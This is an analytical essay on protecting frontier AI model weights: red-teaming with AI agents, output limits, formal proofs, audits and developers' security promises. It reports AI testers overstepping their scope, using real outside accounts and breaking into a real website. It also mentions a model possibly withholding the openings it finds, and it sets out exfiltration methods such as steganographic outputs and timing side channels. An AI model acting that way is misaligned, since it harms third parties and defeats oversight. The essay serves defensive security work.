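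A model asked to test its own containment might not report every opening it finds. The developer could plant known openings and count how many the model reports. This would provide some evidence, although a model that recognised the planted openings could report those and withhold the rest. Having a different model attack the same barriers would be a useful check.

Agents should also reduce the shortage of expert testers, but probably by less than one would expect from their price. If agents did most of the searching in Nevo's proposed quarterly tests, and specialists spent two weeks on each test instead of 12, the tests would need about 17 full-time specialists instead of 100. That estimate assumes the models' reports are easy to check, but AISI's source-code review took up the time of its most experienced engineers.

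Developers are well placed to run these tests because they have their newest models before outsiders do, while independent assessors depend on developers for access. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, often through a connection with strict usage limits. Renting a competitor's model is also a security risk, because the record of the attack, including any passwords the agent finds, would pass through the competitor's servers.

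### How long a pass lasts

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed to break into the Zero Energy network, but by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was getting in every time. A company that had tested a copy of the network with GPT-5.6 Sol could truthfully have reported that a recent frontier model failed to get in. By November, that result would have been a poor guide to what an attacker could do, even though the network was no weaker.

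A model can also fail a test that it has the ability to pass. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, tested seven models on two simulated networks, one requiring 32 steps to attack and the other seven. Performance improved by roughly the same amount each time the testers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. An agent that fails with $100 of computing might therefore succeed with $10,000, which a state could easily afford. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

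In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, models would manage tasks about six times as long after one year and about 200 times as long after three. EU law allows significant financial firms to go up to three years between red-team tests. AISI cautions that the trend is not a prediction, but two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since done significantly better than it implied.

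Test reports should therefore name the model and state its budget, its starting access, whether its safeguards were on and how many runs it made. A developer could then treat a pass as expired whenever a clearly stronger model appears, and repeat the test. Repeating it should take little work, since the decoys, rules and scoring already exist. The NCSC drew a similar lesson from Zero Energy and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

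A stronger model doesn't have to leave the defender worse off. If a developer first runs it against its own network and fixes the vulnerabilities it finds, an attacker who later gets the same model will face a more secure network. This depends on how quickly the developer makes the fixes and whether the attacker already has a better model. A state's best private model could be like a zero-day, because the developer has no copy to test its defenses against.

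### People, buildings and deliveries

Fifteen of the 38 attack vectors in RAND's table involve physical access, supply chains or human intelligence. AI testers can help with a few of these. For example, they can examine the third-party code that a developer uses, and the models found supply-chain weaknesses in AISI's platform. But AI testers can't replace a chip in a server on its way to the data centre or follow an employee through a locked door.

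AI models also mostly can't recruit insiders. A model could write convincing messages to an employee, but a recruiter may spend months finding out what someone wants or fears. Zero Energy had no real users, so its results don't show how well models deceive staff either.

Developers can still use agents to find out what attackers could do after recruiting an insider or breaking into a building. People could test the doors, the guards and the checks on deliveries a few times a year. Agents could then make many attempts starting from the access those routes would provide, such as a researcher's account or a device connected inside the building. As with any test that assumes access, the results would not show how hard that access was to obtain.

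### Tests that harm outsiders

An AI tester can also attack the wrong target. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges and gave them internet access to imitate a human attacker's conditions. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. OpenAI (2026) says two of these involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the range. AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. It noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

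In a separate test by Irregular, the testers told models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them. The invented target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real website.

Cutting off internet access prevents most accidents of this kind but also removes from the test routes that a state would use. A developer could let agents work freely on an isolated copy of its systems and require a person to approve each action in any test that can reach outside. AISI's guided attack worked this way and still found the flaw in its platform.

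## Output limits and formal proofs

A better attacker might succeed where a human or AI tester failed. For some defences, evaluators can get evidence that doesn't depend on the tester's skill. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. An evaluator can reach this conclusion without knowing how a state would break in, but must be sure that nothing else left the building.

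### How long a theft would take

One option in RAND's SL3 benchmark lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, as long as the server limits how much data it releases. In RAND's example, each approved researcher can take out 1 gigabyte a month, and at most 50 accounts have such a quota.

Suppose a model fills 1 terabyte, with 16 bits for each weight. A thief who kept only 4 bits of each weight would need to copy 250 gigabytes. That would take 250 months, or nearly 21 years, through one account. It would take five months through 50 accounts, whether their owners were colluding or a hacker had taken them over. If the useful part of the model is only a tenth of its original size, as RAND advises developers to assume, 50 accounts could copy it in two months.

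| What the thief needs | Size | With one account | With 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 1 TB | 1,000 months | 20 months |
| 4 bits of each weight | 250 GB | 250 months | 5 months |
| A tenth of the original size | 100 GB | 100 months | 2 months |
| A sixteenth | 62.5 GB | 62.5 months | About 5 weeks |
| A hundredth | 10 GB | 10 months | About 6 days |

A quota of one gigabyte per person per month lets 50 people take out 600 gigabytes a year between them. RAND also suggests keeping the server's total output below, for example, 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. Under that limit, copying a tenth of the model would take at least ten years, however many accounts the thief controlled. For 50 people, RAND's two examples differ by a factor of 60, so an evaluator should ask about the limit on total output as well as the quota for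 each person.

These figures are correct only if the limiter works, the thief has no other way to get data out, and nobody finds a better way to compress the model. The last assumption already looks doubtful. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model 16-fold, and its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs efficiently, whereas a thief can repair a damaged copy afterwards with further training, which in this experiment took about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training.

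The small model had 1.5 billion weights. A 7-billion-weight model did much worse at roughly tenfold compression, scoring 48.5 per cent on the same test against about 70 per cent for the original, though the researchers had retrained it on far less text. Brown and colleagues still suspect that larger models are easier to compress, perhaps by 100-fold or more, because compressing a 70-billion-weight model that much distorted its weights only slightly. This evidence is indirect, since a model with slightly distorted weights can still perform badly, but it is a good reason to treat RAND's factor of ten as a minimum.

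### Whether limits are practical

RAND reported "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

The two sides may have had different systems in mind. A gigabyte holds more than 100 million words of English, so a monthly quota of that size would be more than enough for many researchers. A public service is much harder to limit because its customers need the output. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 companion post, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit that let all this text through would delay a thief by only about a day.

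Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made a more hopeful case for using limits to protect a developer's most capable model. It argued that if such a model were going to write vastly more text than it was trained on, the developer would do better to spend more on training. The post gave a 25 per cent chance that limits could cheaply prevent theft by anyone who didn't also get past the data centre's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that compressing the output and limiting uploads would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee.

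Compressing the text that customers receive would allow a tighter limit. The developer puts copies of a small, less sensitive model inside and outside the boundary. The inside copy predicts each word of the large model's answer, and the system sends only enough information to correct the predictions. The outside copy uses this information to rebuild the answer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues reduced chat text to about a tenth of its size this way, which would lengthen a one-day delay to ten days. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers concisely roughly halved the size again, at least for maths and programming problems.

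They also tried having the small model draft an answer and ask the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the ten answers, which total ten bits, have to leave the protected side. On harder tests, this fixed between 7 and 38 per cent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one could solve. The method is too unreliable for a commercial service, but it shows how little data might need to cross the boundary.

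Customers would soon notice a thief who used a service's entire output, so a more careful thief would hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers on a separate, trusted server. Language models choose each word partly with numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A server that has the seed can repeat the calculation, which usually gives only one plausible word and so leaves little room for hidden data.

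On a model with 30 billion weights, this check limited a thief to hiding stolen data in less than 0.5 per cent of the output. For a terabyte model with a terabyte of daily traffic, that would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200. But if the thief could also compress the weights 100-fold, the theft would take only about two days. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues prove limits on how much a thief can hide, given assumptions about what the thief controls.

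Such a short delay can still be useful if it gives staff time to detect the theft and cut the connection. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic has already adopted upload limits. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it would hold even if nobody noticed the theft. Developers can also make slow theft harder by regularly shuffling the order of a model's internal parts. The model works as before, but pieces copied at different times no longer fit together easily.

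### What a formal proof establishes

An output limit needs software or hardware that enforces it correctly. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a component meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. A computer can usually check every step of the proof.

A limiter's specification might be that no account ever receives more than 1 gigabyte in a month. Testers could try a million sequences of requests and still miss one that breaks the rule, while a proof covers every possible sequence.

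Proofs have taken much more work than the code they verify. The best-known verified program of this kind is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts seL4's code at about 10,000 lines and its proof at about 480,000. Writing the code took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the tools took another nine. Verifying all the software in a data centre this way would be infeasible, so developers have to choose a few components that can protect the rest and verify those.

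AI may reduce the work that formal proofs require. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an AI-assisted attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program that encrypts network connections, on a schedule too short to do it by hand. Unlike seL4, this is existing code that wasn't written with a proof in mind, which usually makes verification harder.

### A red team against verified software

HACMS, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested verified software against a human red team in the 2010s. Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The red team had the full design and source code but no physical access to the vehicles, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

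The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. For example, it could take control of the quadcopter in flight. The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved that it would ignore any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The red team attacked the new version for another six weeks and failed to break in.

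In the next phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for the verified, security-critical code and one for ordinary, unverified camera software. They set up the helicopter similarly. This time they gave the red team full administrator access to the camera partition. After six weeks the team could wreck the camera software but could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight controls. DARPA's *HACMS* says that the team later repeated the attack on the helicopter with two test pilots on board and failed again.

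These failures are stronger evidence than most because the red team had broken into the same vehicles before the changes, which showed it could find ordinary flaws. The proof adds evidence about attacks the team never thought of. DARPA says the attackers are "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, but that guarantee holds only if the hardware works as the proof assumes.

DARPA is now paying for similar comparisons. MeriTalk reports that the agency will fund red-team assessments of military systems before and after engineers add formally verified software, with the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone as the first pilot project. An AI developer could run the same comparison on the server that protects its weights.

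### RAND's design for a secure data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies these ideas to a data center that runs trained models and is meant to reach SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. The parts exchange data using formally verified protocols.

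RAND says that this combination can ensure the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send. It proposes using formal methods on the components that most need to be trustworthy, and keeping those components small and single-purpose, which should make proofs more practical. The proofs would not cover the whole building, so RAND's broader conclusion also depends on sound construction, guards and trustworthy staff.

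Data diodes don't remove the need for output limits. A diode could have a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. But a data centre that sends answers to users must have a link leading out, and an intruder who controls the input to that link could send model weights through it.

In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. It now says that an SL5 data centre could be built with proven technologies, though with severe restrictions, namely limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. RAND therefore recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software helps keep a proof valid but would be awkward for a company that changes its product every few weeks. RAND's next recommended step is detailed design and prototyping, so for now evaluators can examine the argument for the design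 but can't test a finished building.

### Where proofs fail

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an online essay, explains that a proof connects a program to its specification but not the specification to the world. The limiter could therefore meet its specification perfectly and still let a thief take too much data. If "a month" in the specification means a calendar month, a thief can take 1 gigabyte on 31 January and another on 1 February. If the limiter counts the contents of messages but not their addresses and other labels, a thief can hide data in the labels.

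Proofs can also rest on parts that nobody has verified. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, and its developer proved that it translates correctly. Fisher and colleagues describe how another researcher tested it and several other compilers with randomly generated programs. The tests found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert and in its description of the hardware, but none in the verified core, despite about six years of processor time.

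Hardware is a particular concern with states because they may tamper with a chip or, as in the attacks on confidential computing, connect a device to the memory. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore calls for formal verification of key hardware components. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth in importance among AI security priorities and formal verification of security properties ninth. But proving that a chip's design is correct doesn't show that the factory built that design or that nobody altered the chip afterwards.

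Side channels can carry data that the limiter doesn't count, even when the limiter works perfectly. If an intruder can slightly delay any answer the model sends, and an accomplice outside measures the delays, each answer can carry one extra bit. A million answers a day would leak about 46 megabytes a year, which is negligible next to the size of a large model, but a billion answers a day would leak 10 gigabytes in 80 days.

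People can also defeat even a perfect limiter. An administrator may have the authority to raise a quota, and a technician could carry the whole model out on a large disk in one trip. Redwood Research suggests a building with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups whose members watch each other. These precautions would help, but nobody can prove that a guard will search properly or that a group won't collude.

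### Testing the assumptions

If the proof is sound, an attacker has to make one of its assumptions false. Evaluators should therefore ask the developer for a list of those assumptions and try to violate each one.

| Assumption | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The limiter counts everything | Try to exceed the limit by splitting files, restarting the machine or changing its clock, and compare its count with a separate meter |
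| No other route exists | Give testers control of the server with the weights and a receiver outside, and trace every cable, backup and removable disk |
| The quotas stay fixed | Try to obtain a 51st account or a larger quota by deceiving staff |
| The model won't compress further | Ask specialists to make the smallest copy that still works |
| The proof applies to the real system | Check that the verified code is the code that is running, and that the hardware matches its description in the proof |

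Separate meters are useful only if they don't share a flaw. Redwood Research suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre-optic cable and measuring it with several systems, some built from unusual hardware in case a state has tampered with the common kind. Another option is to use a cable too slow to carry the weights out quickly.

Finding the other routes is harder because an evaluator can test only those that someone has thought of. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that devices that would monitor data centres under future international agreements on AI must intercept almost all communication to be effective. The same is true of a limiter. The guarantee that no attacker can exceed the limit therefore depends partly on how well people have searched the building for other routes.

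An evaluator can test a specification by breaking the program. If an engineer removes the code that stops users from exceeding their quota and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover the quota. Asking a second team to write its own specification might reveal other gaps, such as the problem at the end of the month.

The compression test needs repeating as compression methods improve. If specialists can shrink the terabyte model to 20 gigabytes, a thief needs to copy at most 20 gigabytes, and might need less with a better method. Copying 20 gigabytes through 50 accounts under RAND's monthly quotas would take about 12 days. The developer could then run an exfiltration trial to test whether its staff would notice and stop the theft in that time.

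## Who tests AI developers, and what has been made public

A developer can learn from an exfiltration trial how well its staff respond to a theft, but everyone else has to take its word for the result. Suppose testers start on the server that holds a decoy, and staff cut them off after they have moved 2 per cent of the decoy. A customer who reads this in a press release can't tell whether the trial happened as described, because the developer would have wanted to announce good news whatever the result.

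### From a private finding to a public claim

Outsiders can rely on a finding only if someone other than the developer has seen the evidence and states what it supports. That person must be able to report a bad result without losing income or access. The statement must also include the test's conditions, such as what access the testers started with and how much time they had.

Outsiders also need to know about tests that went badly for the developer. In the earlier example, the stronger team misses a real opening 20 per cent of the time, and one failed attack by that team lowered the evaluator's estimate that a state could get in from 80 to 44 per cent. Suppose the developer instead hires three such teams, whose misses are independent, and publishes one failed attack if there is any. Out of 100 systems, the state could breach 80, and at least one team would miss the opening in 39 of those.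 All three teams would fail on the other 20. The developer would therefore publish a failed attack for 59 systems, 39 of which the state could breach, so the published result should lower the evaluator's estimate only to 66 per cent. Announcing each test before it begins, with a date for the summary, would remove most of this bias.

The full report usually has to stay private because it would help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving it to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a shorter version covering the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning and the auditor's confidence. Each conclusion would also list the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse if one of them stopped being true.

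### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The widest | Knows the systems, but may share their designers' assumptions | Low, since managers control its budget and careers | The company decides |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Often good enough to imitate criminals, but not the strongest states | Limited, since the client chooses and pays it | Usually needs the client's consent |
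| Independent auditor | Depends on agreed rules | Needs experts in both AI and security, who are scarce | Higher, especially if someone else pays | Can publish conclusions but not every detail |
| Government | Mostly voluntary so far | Potentially the best knowledge of how states attack | No need for repeat business, but interests of its own | Wide in principle, but secrecy rules may prevent it |

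Internal teams find many problems that nobody else could, but even honest teams can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had reached the real internet by mistake. The company disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside review by METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR had not yet reported anything. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

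Brundage and colleagues don't count an internal audit as independent, even if the auditors work separately from the product teams. They also think it isn't enough to pay a hired firm the same whatever it finds, because the firm may still hope for more work. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's income. A firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20 per cent of its income from each, so it would need other clients or a looser rule.

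According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in late 2025 had no more access than an ordinary customer. They worked under confidential contracts, and companies sometimes didn't name them. Most assessed models rather than the organisations that held them. Security testing is an older market with better-established methods, but the auditor responsible for the overall verdict still needs to see the testers' findings. Otherwise, the auditor and the testers may each assume that the other has checked a risk such as poisoned training data.

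Outside researchers may have more freedom to publish than those a developer hires. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. Such a break-in is strong evidence of a weakness, although breaking into part of a company is different from copying its model weights. Outsiders seldom announce failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from news reports.

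### When the experts sell the tests

Few people understand this subject and have nothing to gain from it. *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, makes recommendations on auditing and red-teaming that could benefit Irregular, a testing company that employs three of the paper's authors. Two of the three founded Irregular and own shares in it, and the company's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper's rankings. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper recommends more controls on agents.

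The authors disclosed all of this. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them whether the interviews, workshop and scoring could have favoured the authors' companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Readers can therefore treat the advice with some caution, but they can't tell how much it deserves, because the published rankings wouldn't show, for example, whether an interviewer had steered the experts towards red-teaming.

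The recommendations are somewhat reassuring. Gekker and colleagues say that government red teams could do better work than commercial ones, which would be an odd claim if they were trying to sell commercial tests. This isn't decisive, because Irregular also sells to governments.

Brundage and colleagues also have an interest, because some of their paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits it recommends. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave very few people who could do the work, so the practical question is how to limit the harm those interests cause.

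Financial auditing provides one model for keeping assessors independent. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and it created a board to oversee auditors. A security firm that designs a developer's defences and then audits them has the same conflict of interest, since any flaw it reports may be its own mistake. Gekker and colleagues suggest separating audits from advice, rotating assessors and having outsiders review the quality of their work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation.

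### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor examines | What it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One AI system, some private documents and key staff | There were no glaring problems in that system | Concealment, and differences between documents and practice |
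| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Key systems, logs, past incidents and staff from several departments | The company followed its stated practices in the areas sampled | Systems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Collusion, compromised monitoring and tampered hardware |
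| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with unannounced inspections and several separate teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries to deceive the auditors | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

An assurance level is easy to confuse with a security level. An AAL-3 audit could reliably conclude that a developer's defences reach only SL2. An AAL-1 audit might find nothing wrong and still provide very little evidence of how well the weights are protected, because its technical tests mostly look for dangerous abilities in a model. Anyone quoting a result should give both levels.

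The two scales also address different threats. RAND's levels deal with thieves and spies, while the higher assurance levels deal mainly with companies that deceive their auditors. An honest developer might satisfy its auditors at AAL-3 without knowing that a state had tampered with its servers before delivery. Only AAL-4 addresses such tampering directly, by having auditors take sample hardware apart.

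Higher levels should also reduce errors caused by auditing too little of the company. A developer may protect its customer interface well but leave its training systems exposed, or keep a custom copy of a model in a customer's data centre that nobody thought to include in the audit. An AAL-3 auditor can ask about every copy, and could also demand the reports of all three red teams in the earlier example.

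In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models one of the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the developer to pay, and AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and security clearances.

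### Government red teams and resident inspectors

The main argument for government testers is that they may know how other states attack. A commercial team relies largely on published cases, while an intelligence agency may have watched a foreign service use a new method last month. Gekker and colleagues suggest government-led tests that would draw on such intelligence, with rules for choosing targets, handling sensitive findings and making sure flaws are fixed. A government that can't lend its specialists could still tell a commercial team which methods to imitate.

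Gekker and colleagues also think that continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional exercises. They point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. Other inspectors also visit, but the resident inspectors see the site's day-to-day operations.

A resident inspector at an AI developer could check a control such as two-person approval far more thoroughly than an annual auditor. If staff copy the weights 2,000 times a year, or about eight times per working day, one inspector could examine every recorded request instead of a sample of 25. The inspector could also visit at night to see whether the on-call administrator approves requests alone.

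On-site inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to contain the pressure. The damage had built up over years while the plant had resident inspectors. Inspectors who work beside the same staff every day may also start to share their assumptions, which is a good reason to move inspectors between companies.

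AI developers would be harder to inspect than reactors in some ways. Their systems change faster, and the important work may take place in several offices and rented data centres. If five developers each had ten relevant sites, two inspectors per site would require 100 inspectors. An inspectorate would compete for them with intelligence agencies and the developers, so it might start with the sites that hold model weights.

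Governments also have interests that can conflict with their role as testers. An agency that finds a zero-day in widely used software might prefer to keep it for spying, and a military might want special access to the model. Foreign customers could reasonably see American government testers as another threat. Separating the testers from spy agencies would reduce this conflict, but it might also cut them off from the intelligence that makes them useful.

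### Burden, secrecy and more people with access

Fees for outside audits are small compared with the cost of developing frontier AI. A $1 million audit would equal about half a per cent of what Google reportedly spent on computing power to train Gemini Ultra. The larger burden is probably on the time of security staff, who could otherwise be fixing flaws. Several regulators asking for the same evidence in different formats would take up more of that time for no benefit.

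Developers have legitimate secrets, but Gekker and colleagues don't think a company should be able to use confidentiality to veto an assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This would give the company a reason to find a safe way to show the evidence.

The most serious objection is that assessors may themselves become a route to the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined this problem for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and identified seven risks:

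- theft of the model, by copying its weights or training another model on its answers
- theft of enough know-how to build a similar model
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safety controls
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- theft of an evaluator's login
- access that stays open after the evaluation has ended

The last two make the other risks worse, because an intruder who takes over an evaluator's account gets whatever access the evaluator had. In August 2025, for example, attackers stole access tokens belonging to a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, then used them to take large amounts of customer data. Accidents can be just as damaging. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

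Neither case came from a security audit, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks they list are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The study also leaves out government evaluators, who might carry out the most intrusive tests.

If 30 people can reach the weights and a state has an independent 1 per cent chance of recruiting each of them, it has a 26 per cent chance of recruiting at least one. Adding ten auditors with the same access raises that chance to 33 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that auditors should have to justify giving access to each additional person.

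A security assessor can usually work with a decoy instead of the real weights, but still needs network designs, logs and lists of who has access, which would also help an intruder plan a theft. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving assessors only the access their work requires and setting a date for it to end. Developers can also keep the documents on their own premises and divide them among assessors, so that no single assessor learns the full layout of the defences.

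Brundage and colleagues describe software that lets an evaluator and a developer run a test together without either seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it on Nvidia hardware, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. The software relies on confidential computing, so attacks that forge a machine's attestation would be a concern here too.

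### What developers promise

Developers' main public commitments are in their safety frameworks, which set out what protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. Brundage and colleagues found that seven leading developers all treat information security as a risk category. However, a developer can do this while planning only for attacks by criminals, not states.

| Developer and document | Attackers in scope | Testing promised | Evidence published |
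|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy and risk report of 2026 | Excludes sophisticated insiders and states using novel zero-day attacks | Outside review of risk reports | Risk reports with some parts removed |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | No specific class | Regular security audits by third parties | Public summaries promised |
| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | Depends on the model, from SL2 to SL4 | No specific test of the security level | Mainly results about models' abilities |
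| xAI, framework of August 2025 | Motivated attackers without state backing | No specific test of the claim | A statement that its security is sufficient |
| Meta, framework of February 2025 | No specific class | No specific test against theft | A description of planned restrictions |

The security standard in Anthropic's October 2024 policy excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, for example through novel attacks or recruited insiders. Anthropic promised to evaluate whether a model's weights were highly protected against non-state attackers before using any model that needed its third level of safeguards. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the standard further by excluding sophisticated insiders in general.

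The exclusion remains largely in place. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The exclusion is worded somewhat more narrowly than in 2024, and would no longer cover a state that targeted Anthropic with ordinary phishing. But even a standard state operation can use zero-days, so a developer that doesn't defend against them can hardly claim SL4.

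Anthropic has also changed what happens when its safeguards fall short. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't adequately protect a model before it reached the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, separating what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its security plans, including research into much stronger protection, became public goals that it would grade itself on. This approach is more realistic if no company can stop a leading state without help, but a bad test result no longer has such a clear consequence.

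The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes rules for choosing outside reviewers of the company's risk reports and giving them access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on weight security and on what the company redacted. It also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, of the company's risk assessment. Outside reviewers can judge whether the company's reasoning is sound, but they would need the results of attacks on its systems to know whether the defences work.

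OpenAI's April 2025 framework is more specific about audits. It promises regular third-party checks and a public summary of OpenAI's findings, fixes and main security measurements. It doesn't say which class of attacker the auditors should consider, so two summaries could both report success even if one audit assessed defences against common criminals and the other against a state.

Google DeepMind comes closest to using RAND's scale. Its September 2025 framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. But these recommendations are for the whole industry, partly because one company's precautions achieve less if its rivals don't take them. Gekker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind also specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. The framework doesn't include a test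 for whether a data centre has reached SL4.

xAI named an attacker and said that its security was already sufficient, but gave no test result to support this. Meta promised to restrict its most dangerous models to a few experts and protect them as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That would be very hard to show to be false, since the company can always say that a missing protection wasn't practicable.

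These promises can change quickly, so comparisons should note their dates. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, and a commitment from 2025 may not describe what a company does now. A claim that a developer follows its framework should specify the version.

### Outside estimates

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times described security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating as Faisal, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says only that the two companies are below SL3. The difference matters because SL3 is the level that should stop criminal gangs.

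The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This criticism is reasonable, since an outsider can't easily tell how many copies of the weights exist or who can reach them. But an outside assessor could err in either direction, by missing a strong protection or a forgotten server.

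Other evidence supports the conclusion about states, though not necessarily the exact security level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic's own admission is probably better evidence because it counts against the company's interests. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer protects its models well enough against state attackers, but it presumably knows much less about its rivals' defences than about its own.

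### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the infrastructure they run on. The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it must name the attackers they aim to stop, including outsiders without state backing, insiders and any others they expect. A company that expects a state to attack should therefore include states, but the Code largely leaves it to each company to judge whether to expect such an attack.

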